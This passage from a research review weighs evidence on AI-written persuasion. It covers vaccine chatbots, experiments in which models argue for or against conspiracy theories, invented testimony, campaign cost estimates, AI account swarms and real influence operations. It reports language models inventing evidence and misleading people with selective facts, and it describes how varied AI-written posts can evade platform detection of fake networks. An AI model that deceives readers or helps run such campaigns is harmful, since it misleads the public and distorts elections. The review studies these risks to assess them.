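The HPV conversations provide only weak evidence about emotional messages. Sehgal and colleagues had a model rate how much the chatbots used each of 23 strategies, and personal stories were rated lowest. Parents whose conversations drew more on trusted experts or on protecting the community reported higher intentions to vaccinate afterwards, while those whose conversations contained more personal empathy reported lower ones. Empathy may not have caused the lower intentions, because frightened parents draw more sympathy from a chatbot and may also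 be less likely to vaccinate whatever it says. Parents rated the usual chatbot as more empathetic than the official material, but this gave it no measurable advantage.

A different approach is to let people watch someone else being persuaded. Noels and colleagues describe Sasaki and Inaba's study of dietary advice, in which participants watched an AI playing a peer accept the advice. The aim was to get participants to follow the peer's example without arguing with them directly. A conversion message is similar, but the reader is told about a change of mind that has already happened.

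### Why health may differ from politics

A parent who is wrong about a vaccine is more likely to suffer personally for the mistake than a voter who is wrong about trade sanctions. This could make people read health messages more carefully, but it could also make a single frightening story harder to dismiss. The trials do not show which effect is stronger.

Party loyalty may have weakened the effect of Bai and colleagues' policy messages, but it probably matters less for health messages, at least those about some vaccines. Sehgal and colleagues found no detectable differences in how groups of parents responded to the HPV messages, although a trial of that size would miss small differences. Covid-19 is more political, and in the experiment by Karinshak and colleagues, people who leaned towards the Democrats gave pro-vaccine messages higher ratings, whether the CDC or GPT-3 had written them.

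People can also check a health message with someone they trust. Doctors are still a more common source of health information than chatbots, according to TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?*, and people have no equivalent adviser on a council vote or a carbon tax. A visit to the doctor reinforces an accurate message, and it can correct a false one if the patient still trusts doctors. ChatGPT had little effect on the vaccine sceptics who mistrusted institutions. Alsan and Eichmeyer's experiment suggests that a message from an apparent peer might reach them more easily.

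### Arguing against medical advice

Researchers can't ethically try to talk parents out of a recommended vaccine just to measure how persuasive a message is. If the message worked, a child might go unprotected, and a later correction might not fully undo its effect. Nearly all the trials therefore test messages that encourage vaccination, and researchers have to infer what a harmful campaign could achieve.

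We can't assume that AI messages against the HPV vaccine would shift attitudes as far as the messages for it did in the trials. The trials recruited people with low intentions to vaccinate, which left plenty of room for those intentions to rise. A campaign against the vaccine would mostly target parents who intend to accept it, and nobody knows whether their intentions are as easy to lower. The pro-vaccine chatbots could also draw on a large body of sound evidence, while their opponents would have to rely on rare cases, distortions or inventions.

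But the gap between intention and behaviour may favour harmful campaigns. A campaign for vaccination has to get a parent to a clinic, whereas a campaign against it succeeds if she puts off booking for long enough. Obstacles such as cost, forgetting and a busy week weaken the first campaign and help the second. This advantage should be smaller where vaccination happens at school and a parent only has to sign a form.

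A campaign could also discourage people without much skill, since Civis Analytics managed it by accident with its pro-vaccine "Personal Story".

Researchers could get closer to an answer without risking anyone's health by, for example, inventing a disease and a treatment. They could explain the treatment's benefits and risks, then show each participant an AI-written patient story against it, a factual message against it, or something irrelevant. At the end, they would tell participants that none of it was real. This could compare stories with facts and measure how far people's intentions to take the treatment fall. But people are likely to hold weaker views about an invented treatment than about one their own doctor has recommended, so the size of the fall would be an uncertain guide to what happens with a real vaccine.

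## Are false messages as persuasive as true ones?

In conversation, language models have talked people into conspiracy theories about as effectively as they have talked people out of them. Arguing for the truth has worked better mainly when people were already confident of the right answer, or when a model had to stick to accurate claims. But nearly all of these experiments tested factual claims. Invented personal experiences are a different kind of falsehood because readers can't look them up.

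### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, for example that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75, because firm believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. A model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. The models were allowed to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. A separate model with web access rated 91% of the theories as false.

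The table shows the average change in belief, in points. The last three rows come from the fourth experiment.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

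In the first two rows, the differences between the two directions could easily be due to chance. The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote the theories and lowered belief in them by 14.0 points instead. The effects in that experiment may be larger partly because the newer models wrote about 2,600 words per conversation, twice as many as standard GPT-4o.

None of the experiments had a control group, so the comparison assumes that belief would otherwise have stayed the same. If discussing a theory and rating it again raised belief by 2 points, the true effects in the first row would be 11.6 points for the theory and 14.1 against it. Costello and colleagues cite earlier experiments of this kind in which people who talked to an AI about something else hardly changed their belief, so the error is probably small.

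Although the averages were similar, 16% of those who heard arguments against their theory in the first experiment moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The model left many people thinking that a theory might be true, and persuaded a smaller number to drop one almost entirely. Part of this gap may come from the scale, because belief started at about 55 on average and so more people had room to fall by 40 points than to rise by 40.

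Participants in the first two experiments rated the model's arguments as stronger and less adversarial when it lied to promote a theory than when it argued against one. They also said they had learned more new information from the lying model. They had chosen theories they half believed, so a model that argued against one was also contradicting them.

The new beliefs were easy to reverse. After participants had heard arguments for a theory, the researchers told them all that the AI might have used false information. A second model, which had the full transcript, then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below where it had started.

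The correction came within minutes, addressed what each participant had heard, and followed an admission that the AI might have misled them. Few victims of a real campaign would get a correction this good. Participants gave their last rating right after the correction, so we don't know whether the belief later returned.

### Misleading people with accurate claims

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted a theory, 6% of its claims were clearly false, down from 23% in the previous experiment, and its effect fell by almost two thirds. Its effect when arguing against a theory hardly changed.

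Some of that drop came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. But when it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the effect of the standard version. It could pick suggestive facts, leave out their context and let people draw the wrong conclusion, a technique called paltering. A fact-checker who checked such a message one sentence at a time would find no errors. A campaign against the new bin rounds could use the same technique by truthfully reporting that somebody saw a rat on a trial street, without mentioning that people see rats on other streets too.

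Being allowed to lie therefore seems to help a persuader, but perhaps only when the facts are against its position. In the *Levers* study, telling a model to make up its evidence did not make it more persuasive. That study used ordinary political positions, where both sides have many more honest arguments than someone defending a false conspiracy theory does. The models that lied most were also not the most persuasive. When promoting theories in the fourth experiment, Gemini made false claims 89% of the time and Claude 41%, yet Claude raised belief more. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

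### What people would post

People who believe a theory may not be willing to repeat it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The researchers counted anyone who answered above 50 out of 100 as willing to post.

Among people who heard arguments against the theory, the share willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. Arguments in favour had much less effect. Claude and Grok raised the share willing to post in favour by 8.8 and 8.5 percentage points, both just short of statistical significance. Gemini raised it by 4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

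Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public, where spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. The difference appeared even among people whose private belief had not moved in the direction the model argued for. Nobody posted anything, so the result concerns intentions. If it holds outside the experiment, a campaign can't count on the people it convinces to spread its message.

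### When people already know the answer

People who are unsure whether a conspiracy theory is true may be easy to persuade with false messages. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had AI advisers argue for right or wrong answers to questions about science, logic and probability, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size. The advisers were about as persuasive when wrong as when right among people who were 50% confident in their own answer. With people who were 90% confident, they succeeded about 17 percentage points more often when they were right.

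Truth's advantage also depended on conversation. In one experiment, a chatbot changed people's answers 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. A one-line hint naming an answer changed them 25% of the time when the hint was true and 32% when it was false. A hint is much shorter than a forum comment, but the result suggests that people catch falsehoods partly by asking questions, which they can't do with a static message.

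Whether true messages are more persuasive than false ones can also depend on how the effect is measured. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people earned money for correct quiz answers and got 70.2% right on their own. Accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer and fell by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. The false arguments therefore had the larger effect in percentage points, but the true arguments had fewer answers to change, since people working alone were wrong only 29.8% of the time. Measured as a share of those answers, the true arguments corrected about 41% of the errors, while the false ones spoiled about 22% of the right answers.

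### Early tests with GPT-3

The first studies of AI-written falsehoods used static text, which is closer to the messages this report covers, but they tested only GPT-3, an outdated model.

In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (2023), Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani asked 697 people to judge short posts on subjects such as vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth. Twitter users wrote some of the posts and GPT-3 wrote the others. The table shows how often people judged the posts correctly.

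| | Written by people | Written by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 92% | 89% |
| True posts | 72% | 84% |

In one study, participants were slightly more likely to believe a false post if GPT-3 had written it than if a person had. They were also considerably more likely to recognise a true post as true when it came from GPT-3. They identified GPT-3's posts as AI-written only 37% of the time. Participants knew that some posts were false, and most of the topics were notorious for misinformation, so they were probably more alert than someone scrolling through comments. The study did not measure whether the posts changed their minds.

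*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) measured changes in belief. GPT-3 told 1,192 people whether a headline or trivia statement was true, sometimes with a short explanation. Dishonest explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, though less so when the reasons did not support the conclusion. However, one of the paper's examples labels as deceptive the true statement that an aircraft's black box is bright orange. If other items are similarly mislabelled, some of the persuasive "deceptive" explanations were accurate.

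Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) started *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* with six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably linked to Iran or Russia. GPT-3 wrote new articles making the same points. In December 2021, the researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. Among people who had not read an article on the subject, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 article and 47.4% of those who read the original.

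A little human help closed the gap. Discarding the two GPT-3 articles out of 18 that missed the point raised agreement to 45.6%. Improving the instructions and taking the best of three articles on each subject raised it to 52.7%, but this last figure overstates what a propagandist choosing by eye would achieve, because the researchers used the survey results to pick the best articles.

These effects are far larger than those of most political messages. The claims were about things few readers would know, such as whether Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall, and people answered right after reading an article that gave the answer. Several of the claims were false or debatable, but nobody read a comparable article arguing for the truth. The experiment therefore shows that AI-written propaganda can persuade, but not that it persuades as well as accurate text.

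Later, *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* examined newer models, and *Generative propaganda* tested articles that a state-backed website had published before and after it adopted AI. Goldstein and colleagues had not directly compared the two directions of persuasion. The conspiracy experiments did, though only in conversations.

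### Invented statistics in a debate

Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, tested how persuasive lies are when they are tailored to the listener. Each of 33 participants had four debates with GPT-4o-mini and read two static arguments, on little-disputed subjects such as limits on space tourism. In the most elaborate debate, one copy of the model suggested how to appeal to the participant's background and personality, a second supplied statistics, invented if necessary, and a third wrote the reply. The table shows how often people moved at least one point towards the persuader's side on a seven-point scale.

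| Format | Share who moved |
|---|---|
| Debate with tailoring and invented statistics | 51.0% |
| Static argument by AI | 45.9% |
| Debate with invented statistics | 43.5% |
| Plain debate | 42.7% |
| Debate with tailoring | 34.0% |
| Static argument by a person | 32.1% |

The paper's main comparison is between the top and bottom rows, 51% and 32%. But the top row has an AI instead of a human writer, a conversation instead of a single text, tailoring, invented statistics and a planning stage, and any of these could have produced the gap. To isolate the effect of the invented statistics, the researchers would have needed to run the same debate with genuine ones.

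In the closest comparison of false and true messages, the debate with invented statistics and no tailoring beat the plain debate by 0.8 percentage points. However, the model could use real figures where it had them, so the comparison does not cleanly separate lying from honesty. A static argument written by the AI, with no tailoring and no instruction to invent anything, came within about 5 points of the top result.

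With so few people, the ranking may mean very little. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Treating the top and bottom rows as separate groups gives a rough 95% interval of −5 to +43 percentage points for the gap between them. The human-written argument produced the second-largest average shift, at 0.83 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 1.15 for the elaborate debate. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that the factors are hard to separate.

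### An experience nobody can check

Suppose a campaign against the new bin rounds claims that complaints about rats have doubled on the trial streets. Anyone can check this by asking the council for the figures. Now suppose the campaign posts this under an invented name: "I was all for it until my mum's street joined the trial. By the second week there were rats." The writer doesn't say which street, and there is no record of what her mother saw.

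The rat story is hard to correct. The correcting model in the conspiracy experiments could rebut specific false claims, but the only rebuttal here would be that complaints had not risen across the trial. A reader can accept that and still believe that one street had a rat problem. The story also resembles paltering, since a true account from the one street that did have rats would leave the same wrong impression.

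*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* distinguishes between discrediting a misleading article's source in advance and refuting the article afterwards. Discrediting the source suits invented testimony better, but it requires showing that the account is fake, and a mistaken accusation would smear a real resident.

The same lack of evidence gives readers a good reason to ignore the story. How far it should move them depends on how much likelier they would be to see it if the new rounds really attracted rats:

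*odds after reading = odds before × (chance of seeing the post if there are rats ÷ chance of seeing it if there are none)*

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the rounds attract rats. He expects a resident to post such a story with a probability of 10% if the rounds attract rats and 1% if they don't. The post is ten times as likely if there are rats, so it should raise his estimate to 81%. If there is also a 10% chance that a campaign posts the story whether or not it is true, the two probabilities become 20% and 11%, and his estimate should rise only to 44%. He would be just as sceptical of an honest resident who really saw rats, because he can't tell her from the campaign.

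Some evidence suggests that people can be suspicious of what they read. In the study by Spitale and colleagues, people mistook true posts for false ones about twice as often as the reverse. Participants in *The As-If Machine* sometimes rejected a story because of one implausible detail. But *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* points out that a forum post may reassure people through other users' shared experiences, and in Green and Brock's experiments, labelling a story as fiction made little difference. If a story can change beliefs even when readers know it is made up, proving that the rat story is invented may not undo its effect.

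People are also slow to distrust a bad source unless somebody tells them it was wrong. Jones and colleagues had an AI adviser give four wrong answers in a row, then argue against something the participant confidently and correctly believed. Among participants who had been shown the correct answer after each question, it persuaded 21%, compared with 67% for an adviser that had always been right. Among those who had not been shown the answers, the unreliable adviser persuaded 48% and the reliable one 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. Readers of an invented experience are like the second group, because nobody tells them whether it really happened.

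Posing as a person may also help. Liu and colleagues found that people followed Claude's advice less often after it had argued for a wrong answer while they stayed confident in the right one (60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6%). In the same situation with human partners, people kept following their advice about as often as before. The analysis was unplanned, and the humans were less persuasive to begin with. Readers also can't judge an account by its past messages if it posts once and disappears.

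If readers forget a story's source but remember what happened, any initial suspicion may fade faster than the story. The relevant studies, by Hovland and Weiss and by Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, did not involve AI-written testimony, and the experiments in this section did not test corrections of it. The Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView offered a rare chance to test a correction. When the moderators exposed the accounts, people who had awarded deltas could find out that the abuse survivor and the surrogate mother had never existed, but nobody reported asking them whether they had gone back to their old opinions.

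## How much influence does cheap mass production buy?

A language model can write a short post for about a cent, but the post can only influence people who read it. By a rough calculation, a million text messages might leave about 1,400 people with a changed opinion a month later, and that figure could easily be ten times too high. Researchers who fear AI-run campaigns and those who think the fear is exaggerated broadly agree that text is now cheap, but they disagree about whether more text brings more influence.

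### The steps between a text and a changed mind

A campaign has to get through six steps, and AI helps with some far more than others.

| Step | What it takes | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Posts, replies and new versions of both | Cuts the cost to almost nothing |
| Accounts | Profiles that look real and survive the platform's checks | Supplies life histories and varied styles, but not the accounts themselves |
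| Delivery | Getting the text onto people's screens | Leaves advertising prices and message fees as they were |
| Attention | Somebody reading the text, or replying to it | Allows an instant answer to everyone who replies, but can't make them reply |
| Persuasion | A change of opinion | Does about as well as human writers in a single message, and better in long conversations |
| Persistence | The change lasting until it matters | Makes repeated contact cheaper, but doesn't stop the effect from fading |

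Making one step of a campaign cheaper can't save more than that step cost. If writing makes up a fifth of a campaign's costs, free writing lowers the total by a fifth.

### What a post used to cost

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) gave the first detailed estimate of how much language models could save propagandists on writing. It relied on press reports about Russian operations, mainly the Internet Research Agency, a company that paid people to post under false identities. Reported wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, and workers wrote between 5 and 25 posts an hour, which works out to between 6 cents and $1.91 per post, with an average of 44 cents. Generating a post of the same length with a language model cost about a cent.

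Musser expected most campaigns to have a person check the drafts, which changes the sum:

*cost per usable post = (cost of checking a draft + cost of generating it) ÷ share of drafts that are usable*

If a worker can check five drafts in the time it takes to write one post, checking costs about 9 cents a draft. Generating each draft adds a cent. If three in four drafts are usable, each post costs about 13 cents, 70% less than one written by the worker. Musser tried a wide range of values and found a similar saving when three in four drafts were usable, worth about $3 million over ten million posts. On average, using the model saved money once one in four drafts was usable.

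These figures are now largely out of date. Current models produce usable drafts far more often, and a campaign that didn't check the drafts could generate ten million posts for about $100,000, compared with $4.4 million for human writers. But even $4.4 million is a small sum for a government. Musser also stresses that the estimate covers only the writing, and that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more.

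### The price of a persuaded voter

A better measure of influence is the cost of changing one person's mind. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates this cost by separating whether a voter receives a message from whether the voter then accepts it.

For the accepting step, the researchers recruited 5,198 Americans. Some talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described excellent students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. The chatbot and the teacher's personal story each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points compared with an unrelated video, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. Whether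 the chatbot claimed to be a human or an AI made no measurable difference.

In a second experiment, 5,267 people either talked with a chatbot or saw a real campaign advert, 30 to 60 seconds long, about one of three issues. The adverts were about as persuasive as the chatbot, and slightly more persuasive on one measure.

The cost therefore depended mostly on getting people to receive the messages. Chen and colleagues priced adverts that YouTube viewers can't skip, then tried three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot.

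| Way of reaching voters | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The last column is the cost divided by the effect. For the survey site, $2.39 ÷ 0.05 is about $48. The journal version of the paper gives a range of $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

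The chatbot's apparent advantage comes from the assumptions in the third column. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of an advert's effect in an experiment would survive on YouTube, where nobody has to pay attention. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used 1% for the advert but assumed that the chatbot's whole effect would survive. If 14% of the effect survived for both, an advert would cost about $7 per persuaded voter and the chatbot between $340 and $530.

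People who choose to chat probably pay more attention than people waiting for a video to start, but a hundredfold difference is extreme. The researchers also counted anyone from the Meta adverts who typed a single message as having had a conversation, while people in the experiments typically typed four. A "persuaded voter" here is one more person who supports a policy after five weeks, which is not the same as a vote.

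Nearly all the money went on getting people to talk, while the AI cost only 5 cents per conversation. If the AI had been free, the cost per persuaded voter would have fallen from $74 to $73.

The chatbot was also hard to scale up. The survey site had about 110,000 active American users, which would yield 5,500 persuaded voters if all of them took part. On Meta's platforms, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advert with the reward wrote at least two messages. These figures don't cover fake peers posting in public. Chen and colleagues note that other methods, such as flooding social media, might be cheaper.

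### A million text messages

Results from several studies can give a rough idea of what a large campaign might achieve. Suppose it texts a million different people, and an AI chats with everyone who replies:

*people still persuaded = texts sent × share who reply × shift in support × share of the shift that lasts*

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an American midterm campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. At that rate, a million texts would start 17,000 conversations. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation moved answers to a yes-or-no question about a basic income 21 percentage points towards the side the chatbot argued for. A shift of that size would win over 3,570 of the 17,000 people. In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. That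 would leave 1,428 people, or about one for every 700 texts.

These inputs come from different countries, issues and kinds of question, so the result shows only the likely scale. The 21-point shift probably overstates the effect on people who aren't paid to take part. Participants had been using the researchers' chatbot service for months and had a reason to finish the conversation. Someone who gets a text from a stranger may reply only to ask who it is or tell the sender to stop.

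Other studies suggest different values for each input. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes a campaign with a reply rate of about 0.9%, while a vendor quoted in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* claims 5% to 10%. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | New value | People still persuaded |
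|---|---|---|
| None | | 1,428 |
| Reply rate | 0.9%, as in Wisconsin | 756 |
| Reply rate | 10%, the vendor's highest figure | 8,400 |
| Shift in support | 13 points, as in the college fees experiment | 884 |
| Shift in support | 2.1 points, as in the conversations that promoted Harris | 143 |
| Share that lasts | 14%, as in the contest with expert persuaders | 500 |
| Texts sent | 10 million | 14,280 |

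The reply rate and the shift are the most uncertain of the three rates, since each could vary about tenfold. A million texts would leave 26 people persuaded if all three rates were at their lowest values, and about 8,400 if all were at their highest.

The share of the effect that lasts could also be close to zero. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% remained after five to ten months, but OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that in a test of spoken conversations, hardly any effect on party preferences remained after a week.

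AI helps this campaign mainly with the replies. According to NPR, a person nearly always writes the first text, and the AI takes over when somebody answers. At ten minutes each, the 17,000 conversations would take staff about 2,800 hours. An AI could handle them for $850 at 5 cents each. But AI doesn't make the texts cheaper to send. Each cent per text adds $10,000 to the bill, or $7 for each person still persuaded after a month.

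Sending more texts may also make people less likely to reply. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a group that helps American Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. If doubling the number of texts halves the reply rate, the extra texts persuade no additional people.

People can take in a comment under a news story without replying to it. A comment written as if by a fellow reader may therefore reach a larger share of the people who see it than a conversation would, but it will usually influence them much less.

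### The case for serious risk

Close elections are the most obvious reason to worry about small effects. Joe Biden won Wisconsin in 2020 by a little over 20,000 votes, according to Project Democracy's *Bipartisan business leader ad in WI Supreme Court race*. Each voter who switches sides changes the gap by two, so about 10,000 switchers could have erased that lead. At the rate calculated above, this would take seven million texts, but only about 3.3 million people voted in the state, so texting alone would be very unlikely to overturn even that result. However, a council seat or a local referendum can be decided by a few dozen votes.

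In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) thinks AI may well decide close contests. He imagines a local candidate whose system, running on a single laptop, argues with voters on social media around the clock. He also expects every side to have such tools soon. Much of their effect could then cancel out, and the outcome would depend on who used them better.

The most detailed warning is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article in the journal *Science* by 22 researchers. They define a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep their own identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adjust to people's reactions, operate on several platforms, and need little human oversight. The article is largely a forecast, and the researchers say the harms depend on how platforms are designed and run.

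It argues that varied messages make a campaign harder to detect. Platforms find fake networks by looking for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence. A campaign that posts the same complaint about bins from two hundred accounts is easy to spot, while two hundred different complaints, posted at irregular times, look more like the work of real residents. Musser similarly argues that repeated text is a key sign of coordination, so models offer propagandists an improvement in quality that a cost comparison leaves out.

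A swarm could also test its messages automatically and spread only the versions that do well. Human campaigns have gained a lot from testing. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes how the organisation Working America used early field experiments to find voters who could be persuaded. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition.

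But a swarm mostly collects likes and replies, which measure interest in a post rather than whether it changed minds. Detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations between the effects of two messages would require survey answers from about 40,000 people per message, by the rule of thumb used earlier. Automated testing is therefore much better suited to finding posts that attract attention than posts that persuade. Attention would still be valuable to a campaign short of readers.

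The most distinctive danger is that one source can simulate agreement among many people. People reasonably give more weight to five neighbours than to one if the five formed their views separately. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the new bin rounds attract rats, and each post about rats is twice as likely to appear if the problem is real as if it isn't. Five posts by unconnected residents double the odds five times, which should raise his estimate to 93%. If one resident wrote all five under different names, they count as one post and should raise it only to 46%. If a campaign would have posted them whether or not the problem was real, his estimate should stay at 30%. Before language models, anyone faking the five posts had to produce five pieces of writing that didn't sound alike.

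*Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a report from a NATO-accredited research centre, describes clusters of fake accounts with different roles. One account might pose as a worried parent, another as a sceptic whose doubts the others answer, and another as a "former sceptic" who shows undecided readers how to change their minds. A conversion message could be one voice in such a group.

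There is little direct evidence of how well this works. The swarm article asserts that peers' views change people's opinions more than evidence does, but in the *Levers* experiments, telling people that others agreed was less persuasive than giving them facts. In those experiments, however, a chatbot described other people's opinions, which may have much less effect than seeing what looks like a whole street agree.

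Quantity matters more for some of the harms in the swarm article than it does for changing votes, because these harms don't depend on persuading readers. Thousands of accounts could harass a journalist until she stops writing. Software could also collect fake material for the data that companies use to train new models, even if no human reads it. And if people learn that much of what they read online is fake, they may stop believing real residents too, so being exposed could help a campaign that wants to spread distrust.

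### The case that attention and trust are the limits

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that people have overestimated the influence of generative AI on elections. They found that the large effects many had predicted for 2024 did not appear, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Simon has since accepted that AI can persuade people in experiments and that persuasion is now very cheap in theory, but he still thinks getting people's attention is harder.

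On this view, there was already more misleading text than anyone could read. If a reader sees 50 comments a day, a campaign that adds a million more to the internet doesn't give her time to read more than 50. The campaign's comments can only replace something else she would have read, and they compete with posts from friends, celebrities, news organisations and every other campaign using the same tools.

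The spread of disinformation also depends on demand. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) points out that people may share disinformation because it is entertaining or raises their standing in a group. Someone looking for a reason to oppose the new bin rounds needs only one good story about rats, which a human could have written. Demand therefore limits what AI adds, but it also means that reducing the supply of AI-written text would leave much of the problem in place.

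Tadepalli adds that people in experiments volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their opinions very strongly, and trust the AI by default. An unknown account on social media has none of these advantages. Cheap fakes could also make people more suspicious of strangers, which would hurt the campaigns that use them. The swarm article itself mentions growing scepticism about unverified content and a move towards smaller communities as trends that might limit the damage.

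Both sides can cite Russia's operation on Twitter in 2016. The swarm article reports that 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content, and that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. It attributes this partly to the limits of human labour, which was costly and slow to adapt, and argues that AI could remove those limits. A sceptic could reply that the operation already had plenty of posts but too few readers outside a small group, so more posts wouldn't have helped.

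The disagreement is therefore about whether producing more messages can itself attract more attention. Swarms of accounts might manage this by liking and answering each other's posts, since platforms often show people whatever seems popular. A campaign can gain views this way if the platform's system counts those reactions as real. Otherwise, the swarm's posts mostly reach its own accounts.

### What each side would have to show

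Those who think swarms are dangerous would need to show that adding accounts brings in real, unpaid readers, and that those readers' opinions are still changed weeks later. Another laboratory study showing that AI can change minds would add little, because sceptics already accept that it can. Platforms have the data to check whether adding accounts brings in real readers, because they know how many people saw each post from a network they later removed.

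The second part needs an experiment on simulated agreement. Volunteers could agree in advance to see altered discussions at unannounced times over several months. Researchers would randomly show them one, five or twenty accounts taking the same side, while keeping the arguments the same. A month later, they would compare these volunteers' opinions with those of volunteers who saw ordinary discussions. If twenty accounts had no more effect than one, the most distinctive argument that swarms are dangerous would be much weaker.

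The sceptics can't rely on the absence of visible effects. In the example above, a million texts changed the opinions of 0.14% of the people who received them, too few for an ordinary poll to detect. Even a randomised trial would need about two million people in each group to detect the change. The sceptics would have to show that the number of people reading AI-written posts stays roughly flat as the number of posts grows, and that this holds for comments people come across by chance as well as for texts they have to answer. They would also need to examine small elections separately, because a campaign there might need to persuade only a few dozen people.

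## What have real campaigns done with AI-written messages?

Real campaigns have used language models mostly to write news articles and short comments, and to give fake accounts names, faces and biographies. Invented personal stories are rarer. Most of the operations that companies have exposed reached few people, and there is hardly any evidence on whether those people changed their minds.

### Converts before AI

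In June 2018, a New York hairdresser called Brandon Straka posted a video about leaving the American left. Protothema's *Democratic Party "losing" voters from #WalkAway campaign* (2018) quotes its opening line, "Once upon a time, I was a liberal." According to the fact-checking site Snopes, Straka said that liberal politics no longer matched his values, and websites soon reported a mass movement of people leaving the Democratic Party under the hashtag #WalkAway. No language model was involved, but the campaign relied on messages about political conversion, and people argued about how many of the converts were real.

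Critics said much of the #WalkAway movement was fake. Washington Monthly (2018) reported that Trump supporters had made the hashtag go viral with a lot of help from bots, trolls and Russian accounts. The Russian state outlets Sputnik and RT also covered the movement, and RT interviewed Straka. The claim about Russian accounts relied largely on Hamilton 68, a dashboard that tracked Twitter accounts its designers had linked to Russia. The Daily Dot cited the dashboard as evidence that bot networks were boosting #WalkAway. The firm New Knowledge said #WalkAway was "by far the top hashtag" among the accounts on the dashboard.

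*TWITTER FILES Extra* gives Straka's side and argues that critics defamed him. It points out that New Knowledge did not mention that its chief executive had designed the dashboard. New Knowledge had also found supposed supporters whose pictures came from a stock-photo site. Straka agreed that those were "definitely bots", but he told Snopes that his campaign had not made the stock-photo memes. Snopes could not determine whether the people who made them were connected to the campaign.

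Both accounts could be largely true. Straka was a real person telling his own story, while somebody had invented the converts in the stock photos. The dashboard's ranking doesn't show how much the suspected Russian accounts mattered, because a hashtag can be the most popular one among them even if Americans write nearly all the posts that use it. To show that, critics would have needed to find what share of all #WalkAway posts or views came from fake accounts. An influence operation can also spread a real convert's story instead of inventing one.

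### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly belonged to a Russian influence operation and posed as an American news site, with fictional journalists. *Generative propaganda* describes how it helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One falsely claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated it. The site also needed a steady supply of ordinary news to pass as a real outlet.

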